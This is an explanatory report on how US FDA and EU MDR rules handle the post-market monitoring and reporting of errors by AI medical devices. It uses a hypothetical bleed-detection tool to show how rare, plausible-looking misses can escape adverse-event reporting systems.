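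Integra told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when an adverse event happened, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection with the system or its AI. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits. According to one suit, the company set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify this claim because a court order protects the supporting material.

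A ninefold rise in reports, together with several serious injuries of a similar kind, deserves investigation, even though Integra is right about the limits of what a single report can prove. The company holds much of the information that could explain the rise. Until someone compares errors per operation across software versions, the public evidence cannot show whether adding AI made the surgery more dangerous.

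### Plausible errors and tools outside the database

The wrong outputs that do appear in MAUDE are often ones that a user could see or check. For example, a laboratory can retest a microbe, and a patient can repeat a glucose reading. A June 2025 report alleged that prenatal ultrasound software was mislabeling parts of the fetus, a mistake that a trained user can recognize on the screen. The software's owner responded that the report did not indicate a safety issue.

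Errors that look like normal results are much harder to find in these reports. One detector missed 384 bleeds in US veterans' hospitals. The first systematic review of reports about AI devices included fewer reports than that for 25 devices combined, although the missed bleeds may not have been reportable.

Some errors cannot be identified from a single patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that predicts an 80% chance of disease in someone who turns out to be healthy. The prediction may have been reasonable, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the software gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly faulty, but no individual case would have given anyone a reason to file a report.

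MAUDE also covers only medical devices. Many hospitals now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and it is often unclear whether these products legally count as devices. Clinicians also use general-purpose chatbots that are not sold for medical use. ECRI, a US patient-safety organization, ranked the misuse of chatbots in health care as the top technology hazard for 2026, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care*. The ranking does not show how many injuries chatbots have caused.

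General patient-safety systems could fill this gap because staff can report any kind of event to them, but so far they contain little about AI. Pennsylvania health care facilities reported 326,672 incidents and serious events to the state's system in 2025, according to the Patient Safety Authority (2026), the state agency responsible for it. Earlier, the Patient Safety Authority (2025) had identified "very few" reports in this system that described AI as a cause or contributing factor. It warned that reviewers may overlook AI's involvement when the reporter mentions neither AI nor the product's name.

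Raj Ratwani, who studies the new AI tools and directs a center for human factors research at the US hospital group MedStar Health, called the number of errors and potential safety issues "staggering" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). ECRI has opened a separate reporting pathway for AI events, and one of its vice presidents told HIT Consultant that AI's downstream effects in health care are not yet clear.

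The best data on AI scribes come from a feedback box inside the software. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 50,123 consultations by 470 physicians at a large US hospital system between June 2024 and October 2025. Physicians could comment on each note in the box, which removed much of the effort of reporting. They left 467 comments, fewer than one per 100 consultations, and 415 of the 470 left none.

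The researchers removed comments unrelated to safety, leaving 390 of the original 467. The largest group, 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medications, including wrong doses and misspelled or invented details. Another 67 concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one specialist commented often. The physician who commented most sent 151 of the original 467 comments. The comments therefore show which kinds of error occur, but not how common each kind is or which specialties have the most errors.

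A British survey suggests that such feedback may miss many errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of 141 general practitioners who used AI scribes reported finding errors in 10–30% of the documentation. If 10% of the notes in the US study had contained an error, about 5,000 notes would have been faulty, more than ten times the number of comments. This comparison is rough because the two groups used scribes in different settings and the British figures are doctors' own estimates. About half of the British doctors considered the errors minor or insignificant, and physicians may correct such mistakes without reporting them.

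Physicians miss some of the errors AI scribes make. A presentation published by the National Academies describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor and patient decided to stop it, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." The sentence names a drug the patient was taking and would look normal in almost any other note. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that once a physician signs a note, other people and software can copy, summarize and code it. A doctor who renewed the prescription months later would be relying on a colleague's signed note, with no obvious reason to suspect or report the scribe.

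## What do FDA rules require after an AI device is on the market?

US law requires companies and hospitals to report certain harms once they learn about them, but it does not generally require anyone to keep measuring how often an AI device is wrong. The FDA has required extra monitoring for some individual products. None of these requirements apply to software that does not legally count as a device.

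### Who must report, and when

The FDA device reporting rule, 21 CFR Part 803, covers manufacturers, importers and user facilities. User facilities are hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient centers for surgery, diagnosis or treatment.

| Who reports | Event | Who receives the report | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
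| Manufacturer | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has asked about in writing | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Reportable malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |

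User facilities must also send the FDA a yearly summary of their death and injury reports. They do not have to report malfunctions that caused no deaths or serious injuries. The FDA's summary of the rule, *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, says they can report these voluntarily through MedWatch, the agency's general reporting program.

Physicians' offices have no reporting duty, even when they belong to a larger organization. A family doctor who uses an AI device to check moles for cancer does not have to report a missed melanoma. The manufacturer must report the case if it learns of it and the patient was seriously harmed. The rule also exempts doctors who build a device solely for their own patients. Distributors that only pass a product on must keep records of incidents but do not have to report them.

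The meaning of these duties depends on four definitions:

- A device "caused or contributed" to a death or serious injury if it was, or may have been, a factor. This includes harm that results from the device's design, its labeling or a user's error.
- A "serious injury" is life-threatening, permanently impairs the body, or requires treatment to prevent permanent impairment.
- A "malfunction" is a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim in the labeling. Manufacturers and importers must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.
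- An organization "becomes aware" when an employee has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. In a hospital, this means medical personnel, a group that includes the staff who handle complaints. At a manufacturer, any employee counts, so a call to a support technician can start the 30 days.

The word "may" sets a low threshold for reporting, because nobody has to prove that the device caused the harm. Sending a report is not an admission of fault, and the rule expressly allows companies to deny that their device contributed.

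### One missed bleed under the rule

If the head-scan tool misses a bleed and a radiologist doesn't read the scan until hours later, the duty to report depends mostly on what happened to the patient during the delay.

| Outcome | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist spots the bleed and treatment starts on time | No duty | Must report if the miss is a reportable malfunction |
| Treatment starts late, but the patient recovers fully | No duty | Must report if the miss is a reportable malfunction |
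| The bleed grows during the delay and disables the patient | Must tell the manufacturer | Must tell the FDA |
| The bleed grows during the delay and the patient dies | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the FDA |

The second outcome can be hard to classify. If the delay let the bleed grow until the patient needed surgery to prevent permanent damage, the patient had a serious injury, even if they recovered fully. If the patient would have needed the same surgery anyway, the tool may have had no effect.

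Each duty applies only once the organization is aware of the event. If the radiologist does not know that the tool cleared the scan, the hospital has no information suggesting that a device was involved, and its 10-work-day reporting deadline never starts.

The reporting duty would work fairly well if hospitals recognized every injury. If all the injuries were serious and hospitals reported every one, the manufacturer would receive 10 reports a year after the faulty update instead of 2, a rise that would almost never happen by chance. At the 6% reporting rate used earlier, it would expect only 0.6 reports a year after the update. In either case, hospitals would have no duty to report the other 40 misses.

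Whether the manufacturer must report those 40 misses depends on whether each is a malfunction, and that definition is hard to apply to AI. A scanner arm that moves by itself has clearly malfunctioned. But if a bleed detector is labeled as finding 92% of bleeds, the company expects it to miss 8 in every 100, and can argue that a tool that misses one bleed still meets its specifications. A hospital could reply that the tool is meant to flag bleeds, so when it missed one it did not "otherwise perform as intended". The text of the rule supports both readings.

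The faulty update clearly violates the tool's specifications if they include a limit of one dangerous miss per 100,000 scans. But the company can't tell from a single miss that the rate has risen to one in 20,000. It would have to count misses and scans to discover the malfunction, and Part 803 does not require it to do so.

It is also unclear whether a miss is "likely" to cause harm when only one in five causes an injury. FDA guidance for manufacturers treats a malfunction as reportable unless the chance of death or serious injury is remote. Once a malfunction has caused such harm, the guidance presumes it is likely to do so again. So if the misses count as malfunctions, the company should report every known miss of the same kind after the first serious injury.

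Companies and hospitals also do not have to report an event if a person qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a physician, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to the harm. This person can be a company employee. For a missed bleed, they might conclude that the patient would have deteriorated anyway. The company must keep the information behind the decision so FDA inspectors can check it, but that information does not appear in MAUDE.

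More errors can happen even when everyone meets the deadlines. If a hospital takes its full 10 work days (about 14 calendar days) to report a serious injury and the manufacturer takes 30 more, the FDA learns about it after about 44 days. In that time, the tool processes about 120,000 scans, and the faulty version makes about six more dangerous misses. The FDA learns about a death within two weeks because the hospital reports it directly.

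The 5-day duty can shorten the wait. It applies when a manager or a member of the safety staff learns that a reportable event requires urgent corrective action, and the rule expressly includes learning this from a trend analysis. A company that regularly analyzes its data could therefore become subject to the 5-day duty when a competitor that analyzes its data less often would not.

### What the manufacturer must find out

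*If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a manufacturer to investigate each event and evaluate the cause. The manufacturer must also supply any facts missing from the hospital's account that it already has or could get by contacting the hospital or testing the device. If facts are still missing, it must explain why and describe how it tried to get them. A vendor whose servers record the model version and output for every scan would struggle to justify leaving them out when the form calls for them.

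The many blank fields in reports about AI devices suggest that this duty doesn't always work as intended. The American Hospital Association wants better forms. In comments quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, it objected that the reporting categories are simply malfunction, injury or death, with no details about risks specific to AI. The FDA also uses more detailed problem codes, and the rule allows it to add or change them, so it could probably add codes for drift or invented text without a new regulation.

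Hospitals must keep their file on an event for two years, and manufacturers must keep theirs for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. An investigator who suspects an old software version may therefore find that hospitals have already discarded their files. The FDA generally may not disclose which hospital sent a report, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether ten reports came from ten hospitals or from one. These rules apply whether the FDA publishes the reports in MAUDE or on a newer platform like the one it launched for drug reports in March 2026.

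A voluntary program that began in August 2018 lets some manufacturers report malfunctions in quarterly summaries instead of one by one. Deaths and serious injuries still require individual reports. Summaries save work but delay information. Because one summary can cover many similar events, an analyst who counted each summary as one event would underestimate the number of malfunctions.

### Corrections, complaints and surveillance orders

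A company that fixes a dangerous fault may have to tell the FDA even if nobody was hurt. *Reports of corrections and removals*, a section of Part 806 in the same code, requires a written report when a manufacturer or importer corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health. The report is due within 10 working days of starting the correction or removal. Software updates can count as corrections. If the head-scan tool's vendor found the extra misses and restored the old version, it would normally have to report this. An update that only makes the display faster would not need a report. Companies must keep a record of corrections they don't report, including their reasons for not reporting them.

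Many of these reports start as complaints. A complaint is any written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a deficiency in a device after its release, so a radiologist's comment in a feedback box can be one. The manufacturer must review it and decide whether Part 803 requires a report. The FDA's revised quality rule, which took effect on February 2, 2026, incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at device companies. The standard requires companies to monitor feedback, handle complaints and correct products that do not meet requirements. According to RAPS, problems with complaint handling and feedback are among those that inspectors have recorded most often under the new rule.

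The FDA can also order a company to study a device already on the market. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows such orders for moderate- and high-risk devices in certain cases, including when a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The head-scan tool could meet that condition. The FDA has used this power for devices such as metal hip implants and pelvic mesh.

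A software fault can cause many errors before surveillance ordered by the FDA begins. The company has 30 days to submit a plan and up to 15 months after the order to start the surveillance. In 15 months, the faulty version would make about 62 dangerous misses. The FDA must also suspect a problem or see a reason for concern before it issues an order, so the power is more useful for measuring a known risk than for discovering an unknown one.

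### When monitoring is mandatory

No general FDA rule requires companies to measure the accuracy of every AI device at regular intervals. The quality rule comes closest by requiring companies to collect and use feedback from the market. But a company can gather complaints diligently without ever comparing its tool's outputs with the final diagnoses. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the quality rule requires new verification after release when a design changes, but an AI's performance can drift without any design change.

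The FDA can make monitoring mandatory for individual devices in several ways. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, and the FDA can require further studies as a condition of that approval. Some new types of device reach the market through a process called De Novo, in which the FDA creates a category and sets "special controls" for every product in it, which can include monitoring. RAPS reported that an FDA official told a meeting of the agency's advisers that De Novo was a possible route for generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content).

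In January 2024, the FDA authorized DermaSensor, a handheld AI device that helps doctors assess skin lesions for cancer. As a condition of authorization, the manufacturer had to test the device further after release, including in patient groups with few melanomas in the earlier studies. The FDA can therefore require follow-up when it sees a specific gap in the evidence.

Such conditions cover few AI devices. AHA says that over 96% of AI-enabled devices reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. These devices must meet any special controls for their type, but those often concern testing before release. The head-scan tool would belong to the FDA's category for radiology triage software, whose special controls cover testing and labeling but don't require the vendor to track missed bleeds after release.

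A predetermined change control plan can also create a duty. In the plan, the company describes future updates, how it will test them and what risks they could create. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them.

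If the plan includes monitoring, the company must do that monitoring to keep using the plan. How much protection the plan gives depends on its tests. If the plan for the head-scan tool required a clean result on 3,000 scans before each update, the faulty version would pass about 86% of the time, and the company could then install it at 200 hospitals without breaking any rule.

Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers* describes the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on how developers should manage AI devices throughout their life, including monitoring them after release. The draft encourages developers to engage with the agency "early and often". Guidance does not bind companies, even when final, but a company that ignores it may face more questions when it applies for authorization.

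| Source of the duty | Legally binding? | What it adds to the search for rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| Part 803 | Yes | Reports of known harms and some malfunctions |
| Part 806 | Yes | Reports of corrections that reduce a health risk |
| 2026 quality rule | Yes | Review of complaints and other feedback |
| Approval conditions and special controls | Yes, for the devices they cover | Further studies or monitoring, if the FDA includes them |
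| Change control plan | Yes, for companies that use one | Tests of updates, and monitoring if the plan includes it |
| Section 522 order | Yes, for the company that receives it | A study of a specific safety question |
| January 2025 lifecycle guidance | No | Advice on managing performance after release |

### Decision support that is not a device

Some clinical AI escapes every duty in the table because Congress excluded it from the definition of a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software that meets all four of these conditions:

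1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

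The head-scan tool fails the first condition because it analyzes images, so it is a device. Software that recommends treatment directly to patients fails the third. A program that reads a patient's chart, suggests an antibiotic and shows a doctor the guideline behind the suggestion could meet all four. If it did, and it overlooked an allergy, neither the hospital nor the developer would have to report the error under Part 803, even if the patient died. Staff could still report it to the hospital's safety system.

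The FDA explained how it interprets these conditions in guidance it updated in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), two of the considerations are whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgment and whether the professional can check the basis for the recommendation. Chatbots are difficult to classify this way because one may start with general information and become more directive as the conversation continues.

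The fourth condition protects patients only if clinicians check the recommendation. A doctor with two minutes may accept a plausible suggestion without opening the guideline, and the software still meets the condition because the guideline was available. The exclusion removes the reporting duty even for errors that look like normal advice, which a clinician's check may miss.

Companies have a clear incentive to stay outside the device rules. A lawyer quoted by the trade publication MedTech Dive described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space." 24x7, a magazine about medical equipment, reports that the AHA asked the FDA not to extend any new monitoring standards to excluded decision support or administrative software, warning that this could create unnecessary barriers and draw attention away from riskier uses. The request may be reasonable for scheduling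 software, but an excluded tool that recommends drugs can also injure patients.

### The dispute over existing quality systems

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the topics included performance metrics, monitoring tools, data sources and triggers for reassessing a device. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025.

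Device companies largely argued that they already have the necessary systems. The trade group AdvaMed told the FDA "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI", and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) pointed to the quality rule's requirements for feedback and complaints. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said that manufacturers already collect and assess device logs as well as complaints. A second framework would create duplicate work, and companies have a legal duty to act on faults they discover.

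But people complain only about errors they notice, and a company can find a missed bleed from device logs only by comparing them with the radiologist's finding or a later diagnosis, both of which are usually in the hospital's records. Companies could make such comparisons part of their existing quality systems, and AdvaMed's position would be stronger if they were required to.

According to MedTech Dive, MDMA also suggested that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves after release, may carry less risk and not need monitoring. It accepted that models which update themselves could need specific monitoring. A locked model avoids errors caused by self-updating, but its inputs can still drift, as in the Ontario X-ray data, and each vendor update can introduce a new fault.

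Hospitals and medical groups agreed that AI devices need monitoring but wanted manufacturers to do it. AHA also described large differences in resources between hospitals, which is a reasonable concern because a small hospital may have nobody who can evaluate an AI system. A manufacturer could also combine data from all 200 hospitals, but it cannot count misses unless hospitals share patients' eventual outcomes.

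### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. Generative AI devices accept open-ended inputs and can give different answers to the same question, so they are hard to test fully before release. The FDA therefore asked whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at authorization in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

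According to Arnold & Porter, the paper suggests that companies could monitor devices by periodically repeating a standard set of tests (re-benchmarking), having clinicians periodically check a sample of real outputs (sampled review), and watching for signs of declining performance. The FDA asked who should do this work and how companies could detect changes to a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that many other products use as a base. If another company updates that model, the device's behavior may change even though its manufacturer has done nothing.

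For rare errors, these methods have the same limits as tests before release. If clinicians reviewed a random 3,000 outputs from the head-scan tool, they would have about a 14% chance of seeing at least one of the faulty update's misses. A monitoring requirement would therefore need to specify the smallest increase in dangerous errors that the company must be able to detect, and how quickly it must detect it.

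The proposed exchange also carries a risk for patients. Monitoring is already needed to detect rare errors. If the FDA also relaxed its demands on common errors, patients would depend on monitoring for those too, and it might start late or work badly. The exchange makes more sense if the FDA can restrict or withdraw a device when its company fails to deliver the promised data.

Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, a question the FDA says its paper does not address. She says the agency has offered a similar exchange in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to use it.

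RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper. Provider groups wanted the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance because they saw the companies as best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In November, the American Medical Association published a brief that assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organizations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Dividing responsibility this way suits monitoring better, since developers control the software and hospitals hold most of the evidence about patients.

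In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports matching monitoring to risk but warns against sharp categories. If a slight difference in wording greatly increased a product's obligations, companies might design products to avoid the stricter category instead of reducing the danger. The Chamber also wants the FDA to determine first whether each function is a device.

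The discussion paper is not draft guidance, and Covington expects formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but important guidance came years later. If policy on generative AI follows the same path, hospitals will use many generative AI products before the FDA settles how companies should monitor them.

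The FDA has given ECRI, a patient-safety organization, a contract to help develop a framework intended to measure how AI devices perform over time where clinicians use them. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced this on November 18, 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names.

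ECRI has also extended its device-problem reporting network to cover AI and has begun to receive reports. The network depends on people noticing errors, while the FDA project could eventually measure errors that nobody reports. Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to override it, suspend it across a unit and return it to use. Part 803 sets deadlines for reporting a serious injury but does not require a hospital to switch off the software that may have contributed to it.

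## What do EU rules require after an AI device is on the market?

EU law requires manufacturers to look for problems with every device they sell and to report the serious ones they learn about. Even a bleed that the device missed but a radiologist caught in time can be reportable. But manufacturers largely decide which errors to count and what error rate is normal, and hospitals' reporting duties depend mostly on national law.

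The main EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), covers software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis, prediction, treatment or other medical purposes. Unlike the US definition of a device, the EU definition has no exception for decision-support software whose reasoning a doctor can check. A program that reads a patient's chart and suggests an antibiotic would therefore probably be a device in the EU even if it is not one in the US.

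### A duty to look for problems

Article 83 requires manufacturers to run a surveillance system suited to "actively and systematically gathering, recording and analysing relevant data" throughout a device's life. They must use the results to update their risk assessment, detect trends and decide whether to correct the product. Article 84 requires a written plan with thresholds for judging whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks.

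These duties go further than the US quality rule, but Article 83 does not specifically require a company to compare its tool's outputs with patients' final diagnoses. It also does not set the smallest increase in errors that the company must be able to detect. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents all the member states, publishes guidance that is not legally binding. Its *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023) lists literature searches, registry data and questionnaires as possible sources of information, but none of these is likely to reveal 50 dangerous misses among a million scans.

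MDCG published guidance on postmarket surveillance systems on December 19, 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR*). According to a summary in IPN's *MDCG 2025-10*, a surveillance plan should cover proactive data collection and defined methods, among other things. A vendor that could obtain radiologists' findings but never used them might struggle to defend its plan.

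The regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Class I manufacturers write a surveillance report and update it when necessary. Manufacturers in the other classes write a periodic safety update report and must update it at least every two years for class IIa and at least every year for classes IIb and III. Diagnostic software belongs in a higher class if a wrong decision could do more harm, so the head-scan tool would probably be in class IIb or III.

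The periodic report must state the volume of sales, the estimated size of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. This is the denominator that most report databases lack. The report goes to the notified body, an independent organization that certifies devices, but is not automatically made public. The notified body must review every report on a class III device. For most other devices, the manufacturer only has to make the report available to the notified body and, on request, to regulators.

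A yearly report is also slow. If the vendor installed the faulty update just after finishing one report, the tool would make about 50 dangerous misses before the next one.

### When a missed bleed is a serious incident

Article 87 requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the national regulator. Under the EU's definitions, an incident can be a malfunction, a deterioration in performance, inadequate information from the manufacturer, an undesirable side effect or a use error caused by the device's design. It is serious if it directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health, whether temporary or permanent, or a serious public health threat.

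The 2023 guidance counts misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and delayed treatment as indirect harm. The first revision kept this list and added the example of a blood pressure monitor whose wrong readings lead to a wrong dose (quoted in Casus Consulting, 2024). The second revision, from January 2025, is the current version on the European Commission's *Guidance* page. Kemp describes its changes as editorial, so the list should still apply.

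An event can be serious even if nobody was hurt. MDCG tells manufacturers to consider what might have happened in less fortunate circumstances, for instance if a third party had not intervened. If they cannot rule out serious harm, they must report the event. The table applies this test to the head-scan tool, assuming the miss counts as an incident.

| Outcome | Why it can be a serious incident | Manufacturer's deadline |
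|---|---|---|
| The radiologist spots the bleed and treatment starts on time | The bleed might have caused serious harm if the radiologist had read the scan later | 15 days |
| Treatment starts late, but the patient recovers fully | The delay might have caused serious harm | 15 days |
| The bleed grows during the delay and disables the patient | The delay led to a serious deterioration | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unanticipated |
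| The bleed grows during the delay and the patient dies | The delay led to a death | 10 days |

A vendor could hardly dispute the first row by claiming that radiologists' review rules out serious harm, because one dangerous miss in five injures a patient. Radiologists do read every scan, so the vendor could argue that catching the bleed was not luck, and OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026), an explainer from a company that sells compliance tools, does advise manufacturers to consider how well existing safeguards work.

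The deadlines are counted in calendar days from when any employee or representative of the manufacturer first receives information about the event. The manufacturer must report sooner if it has already found that its device may have caused the harm. If facts are missing, it must still report on time, but it can send an incomplete report and add to it later. It must also report events that it is unsure are reportable. It can later mark a report as non-reportable if its investigation shows that the event was not a serious incident.

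MDCG considers a harm "unanticipated" only if the manufacturer left it out of its risk analysis. Any competent analysis of a bleed detector would include disability after a missed bleed, so the 15-day limit would usually apply. The 10-day limit is more likely to apply to a harm that nobody had considered.

### Are expected misses incidents?

How the table applies to a missed bleed depends on whether the miss counts as a malfunction or a deterioration in performance. MDCG describes both as a failure to achieve or maintain the performance the manufacturer intended. As in the US, a vendor can argue that one miss is within the error rate on its label.

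EU law deals with this problem more clearly for laboratory tests, which have their own regulation. The first revision of MDCG's guidance says manufacturers should monitor "expected erroneous results" through trends if they documented and quantified them in advance. The device regulation has no such category for imaging software. It exempts documented side effects from individual reports, but the guidance defines a side effect as an unwanted medical effect in the body from normal use, and a missed bleed does not fit that definition.

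Reporting every miss individually could be impractical for a weak tool. At the rate in the US veterans' data, a tool that processed a million scans a year would miss about 6,600 bleeds, or 18 a day. Article 87 allows periodic summaries of similar serious incidents if the incidents are common and well documented, or if the manufacturer has identified the cause or begun a correction. The regulator must agree to the format, content and frequency. Summaries would work well for common misses if they included the number of scans, but they would be less useful for a new kind of miss if the manufacturer grouped it with the old ones.

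The exemption for expected errors should matter less for the hypothetical tool. If its documentation accepts one dangerous miss per 100,000 scans, the faulty version's rate of one in 20,000 is a deterioration in performance. As under US rules, the vendor would have to either count misses to discover this or report each one as a precaution.

Drift can also be a deterioration in performance. If hospitals buy a new scanner model and the tool starts to miss more bleeds on that scanner's images, the tool has failed to maintain its intended performance even though its code hasn't changed. This holds only if the hospitals followed the instructions. If the instructions exclude the new scanner, the vendor could blame the hospitals, although unclear instructions can themselves be an incident.

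EU rules on use errors are narrower than US rules, under which a user's error can make an event reportable whatever caused the error. In the EU, a use error is an incident if it results from the device's design, but not if it results from simple inattention. For example, if a tool puts a green check mark on cleared scans and a tired doctor takes it as a final diagnosis, the vendor should investigate whether the check mark caused the error before attributing it to inattention.

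Manufacturers must report a serious public health threat within 2 days. MDCG says such a threat will usually involve more than one isolated case, and that manufacturers may need to analyze many events to recognize it. Fifty misses spread over a year would probably not qualify, but an update that made the tool report every scan as negative might. If 2.7% of scans contain a bleed, that version would miss about 74 bleeds a day.

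The broad definition helps only if the manufacturer learns of the misses. If all 50 were reportable but the manufacturer heard about only 6% of them, it would have 3 to report. A manufacturer that compared outputs with radiologists' findings could learn of all 50 and would then have to report them, which might make it look worse in the regulator's files than a competitor that had never checked.

### What baseline makes a rise significant?

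Under Article 88, manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may create an unacceptable risk. They measure the increase against the "foreseeable frequency or severity" in their own technical documentation and product information. Their surveillance plan must specify the statistical method and the observation period.

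The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a tool is labeled as finding 92% of bleeds, and dangerous misses are a rare kind of miss. If 2.7% of a million scans a year contain a bleed, the label implies 2,160 missed bleeds a year. The faulty update adds 40 dangerous misses.

| Baseline | Expected in a year | Found after the update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missed bleeds, with every miss counted | 2,160 | 2,200 | Not significant, because chance alone moves the count by about 90 either way |
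| Dangerous misses, with every miss counted | 10 | 50 | Clearly significant |
| True number of dangerous misses, compared with reports | 10 | 3 | Looks like an improvement |
| Earlier reports of dangerous misses | 0.6 | 3 | Significant at the 5% level, since chance would produce 3 or more about 2% of the time |

The third comparison is wrong because it compares a count of actual errors with a count of reports. The fourth compares two counts of reports, but a news story or a new report button could cause the same rise. Only the second reliably shows the fault, and it requires the vendor to find misses that nobody reported.

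Article 88's duty to report trends also excludes serious incidents. If every dangerous miss is serious, the vendor must report each one individually but does not have to report a trend. The vendor would still have to look for a rise under Article 83, and a regulator could notice one by counting the individual reports. If the vendor decides that the misses are not serious, trend reporting applies instead. The worst case is a vendor that treats expected misses as normal performance rather than as incidents, because it would then not have to report them individually or as a trend.

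MDCG's draft *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025) says manufacturers should count events worldwide. This suits software, since hospitals in many countries may run the same faulty version. The draft's examples include a significant increase in expected false negatives from a laboratory test. For devices under the regulation that covers the head-scan tool, the examples include skin irritation and nausea but no missed diagnoses. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen's *MDR Article 88 Trend Reporting* (2026).

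The measured rate also depends on the denominator. The European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*, draft guidance from September 2025, lets manufacturers choose among several, including units distributed, active installations and tests performed. If the 200 hospitals did twice as many scans, dangerous misses would double even though the tool hadn't changed. The rate per installation would also double, because there would still be 200 installations, but the rate per scan would correctly stay the same.

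A full trend report must give the number of events and devices for two periods before the one in which the manufacturer detected the trend. This would let a regulator check whether the rise was sudden. But Article 88 sets no deadline in days, and MDCG's draft says manufacturers should complete a preliminary analysis before they send the first report. Manufacturers may also change their thresholds after investigating. That is reasonable if the old threshold was a poor estimate, but it could also lead them to treat the faulty update's error rate as normal. Regulators can make their own assessment and order the manufacturer to act.

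### Investigation and correction

Article 89 requires a manufacturer that reports a serious incident to investigate it without delay and send the regulator a final report. The regulator monitors the investigation and can start its own. The regulator must consider the problem's likely cause, how easily people can detect it, how likely it is to recur and how often people use the device.

Until it has told the regulator, the manufacturer must not alter the device during its investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the cause. For software, this is a good reason to keep a copy of the suspected version and its settings. Overwriting that version on every server could make it impossible to test the software that missed the bleeds.

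If incidents with the same device raise concern in more than one member state, the national regulators must coordinate their assessments. By default, the regulator in the manufacturer's home country leads. Software faults may need this coordination more than most other faults, since the regulator in one country may see only two or three of the missed cases.

Restoring an older software version for safety reasons is a field safety corrective action, the EU term for a correction that reduces the risk of a serious incident. The manufacturer must report it to regulators in advance unless the correction is urgent. It must also send users a safety notice that explains the malfunction without understating the risk. Advance reporting lets regulators question a weak repair, and the exception for urgent cases lets the manufacturer replace a dangerous version without waiting.

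### What hospitals and clinicians must report

The device regulation requires manufacturers to report incidents. Article 87 requires member states only to "encourage and enable" health professionals, users and patients to report suspected serious incidents, for example through information campaigns.

National law can go further. A German ordinance requires anyone who uses or operates devices professionally to report suspected serious incidents to the federal regulator without delay. A hospital therefore has to check the rules in its own country. Report counts are also hard to compare across countries, since a tool may have more reports in one country only because hospitals there must report by law.

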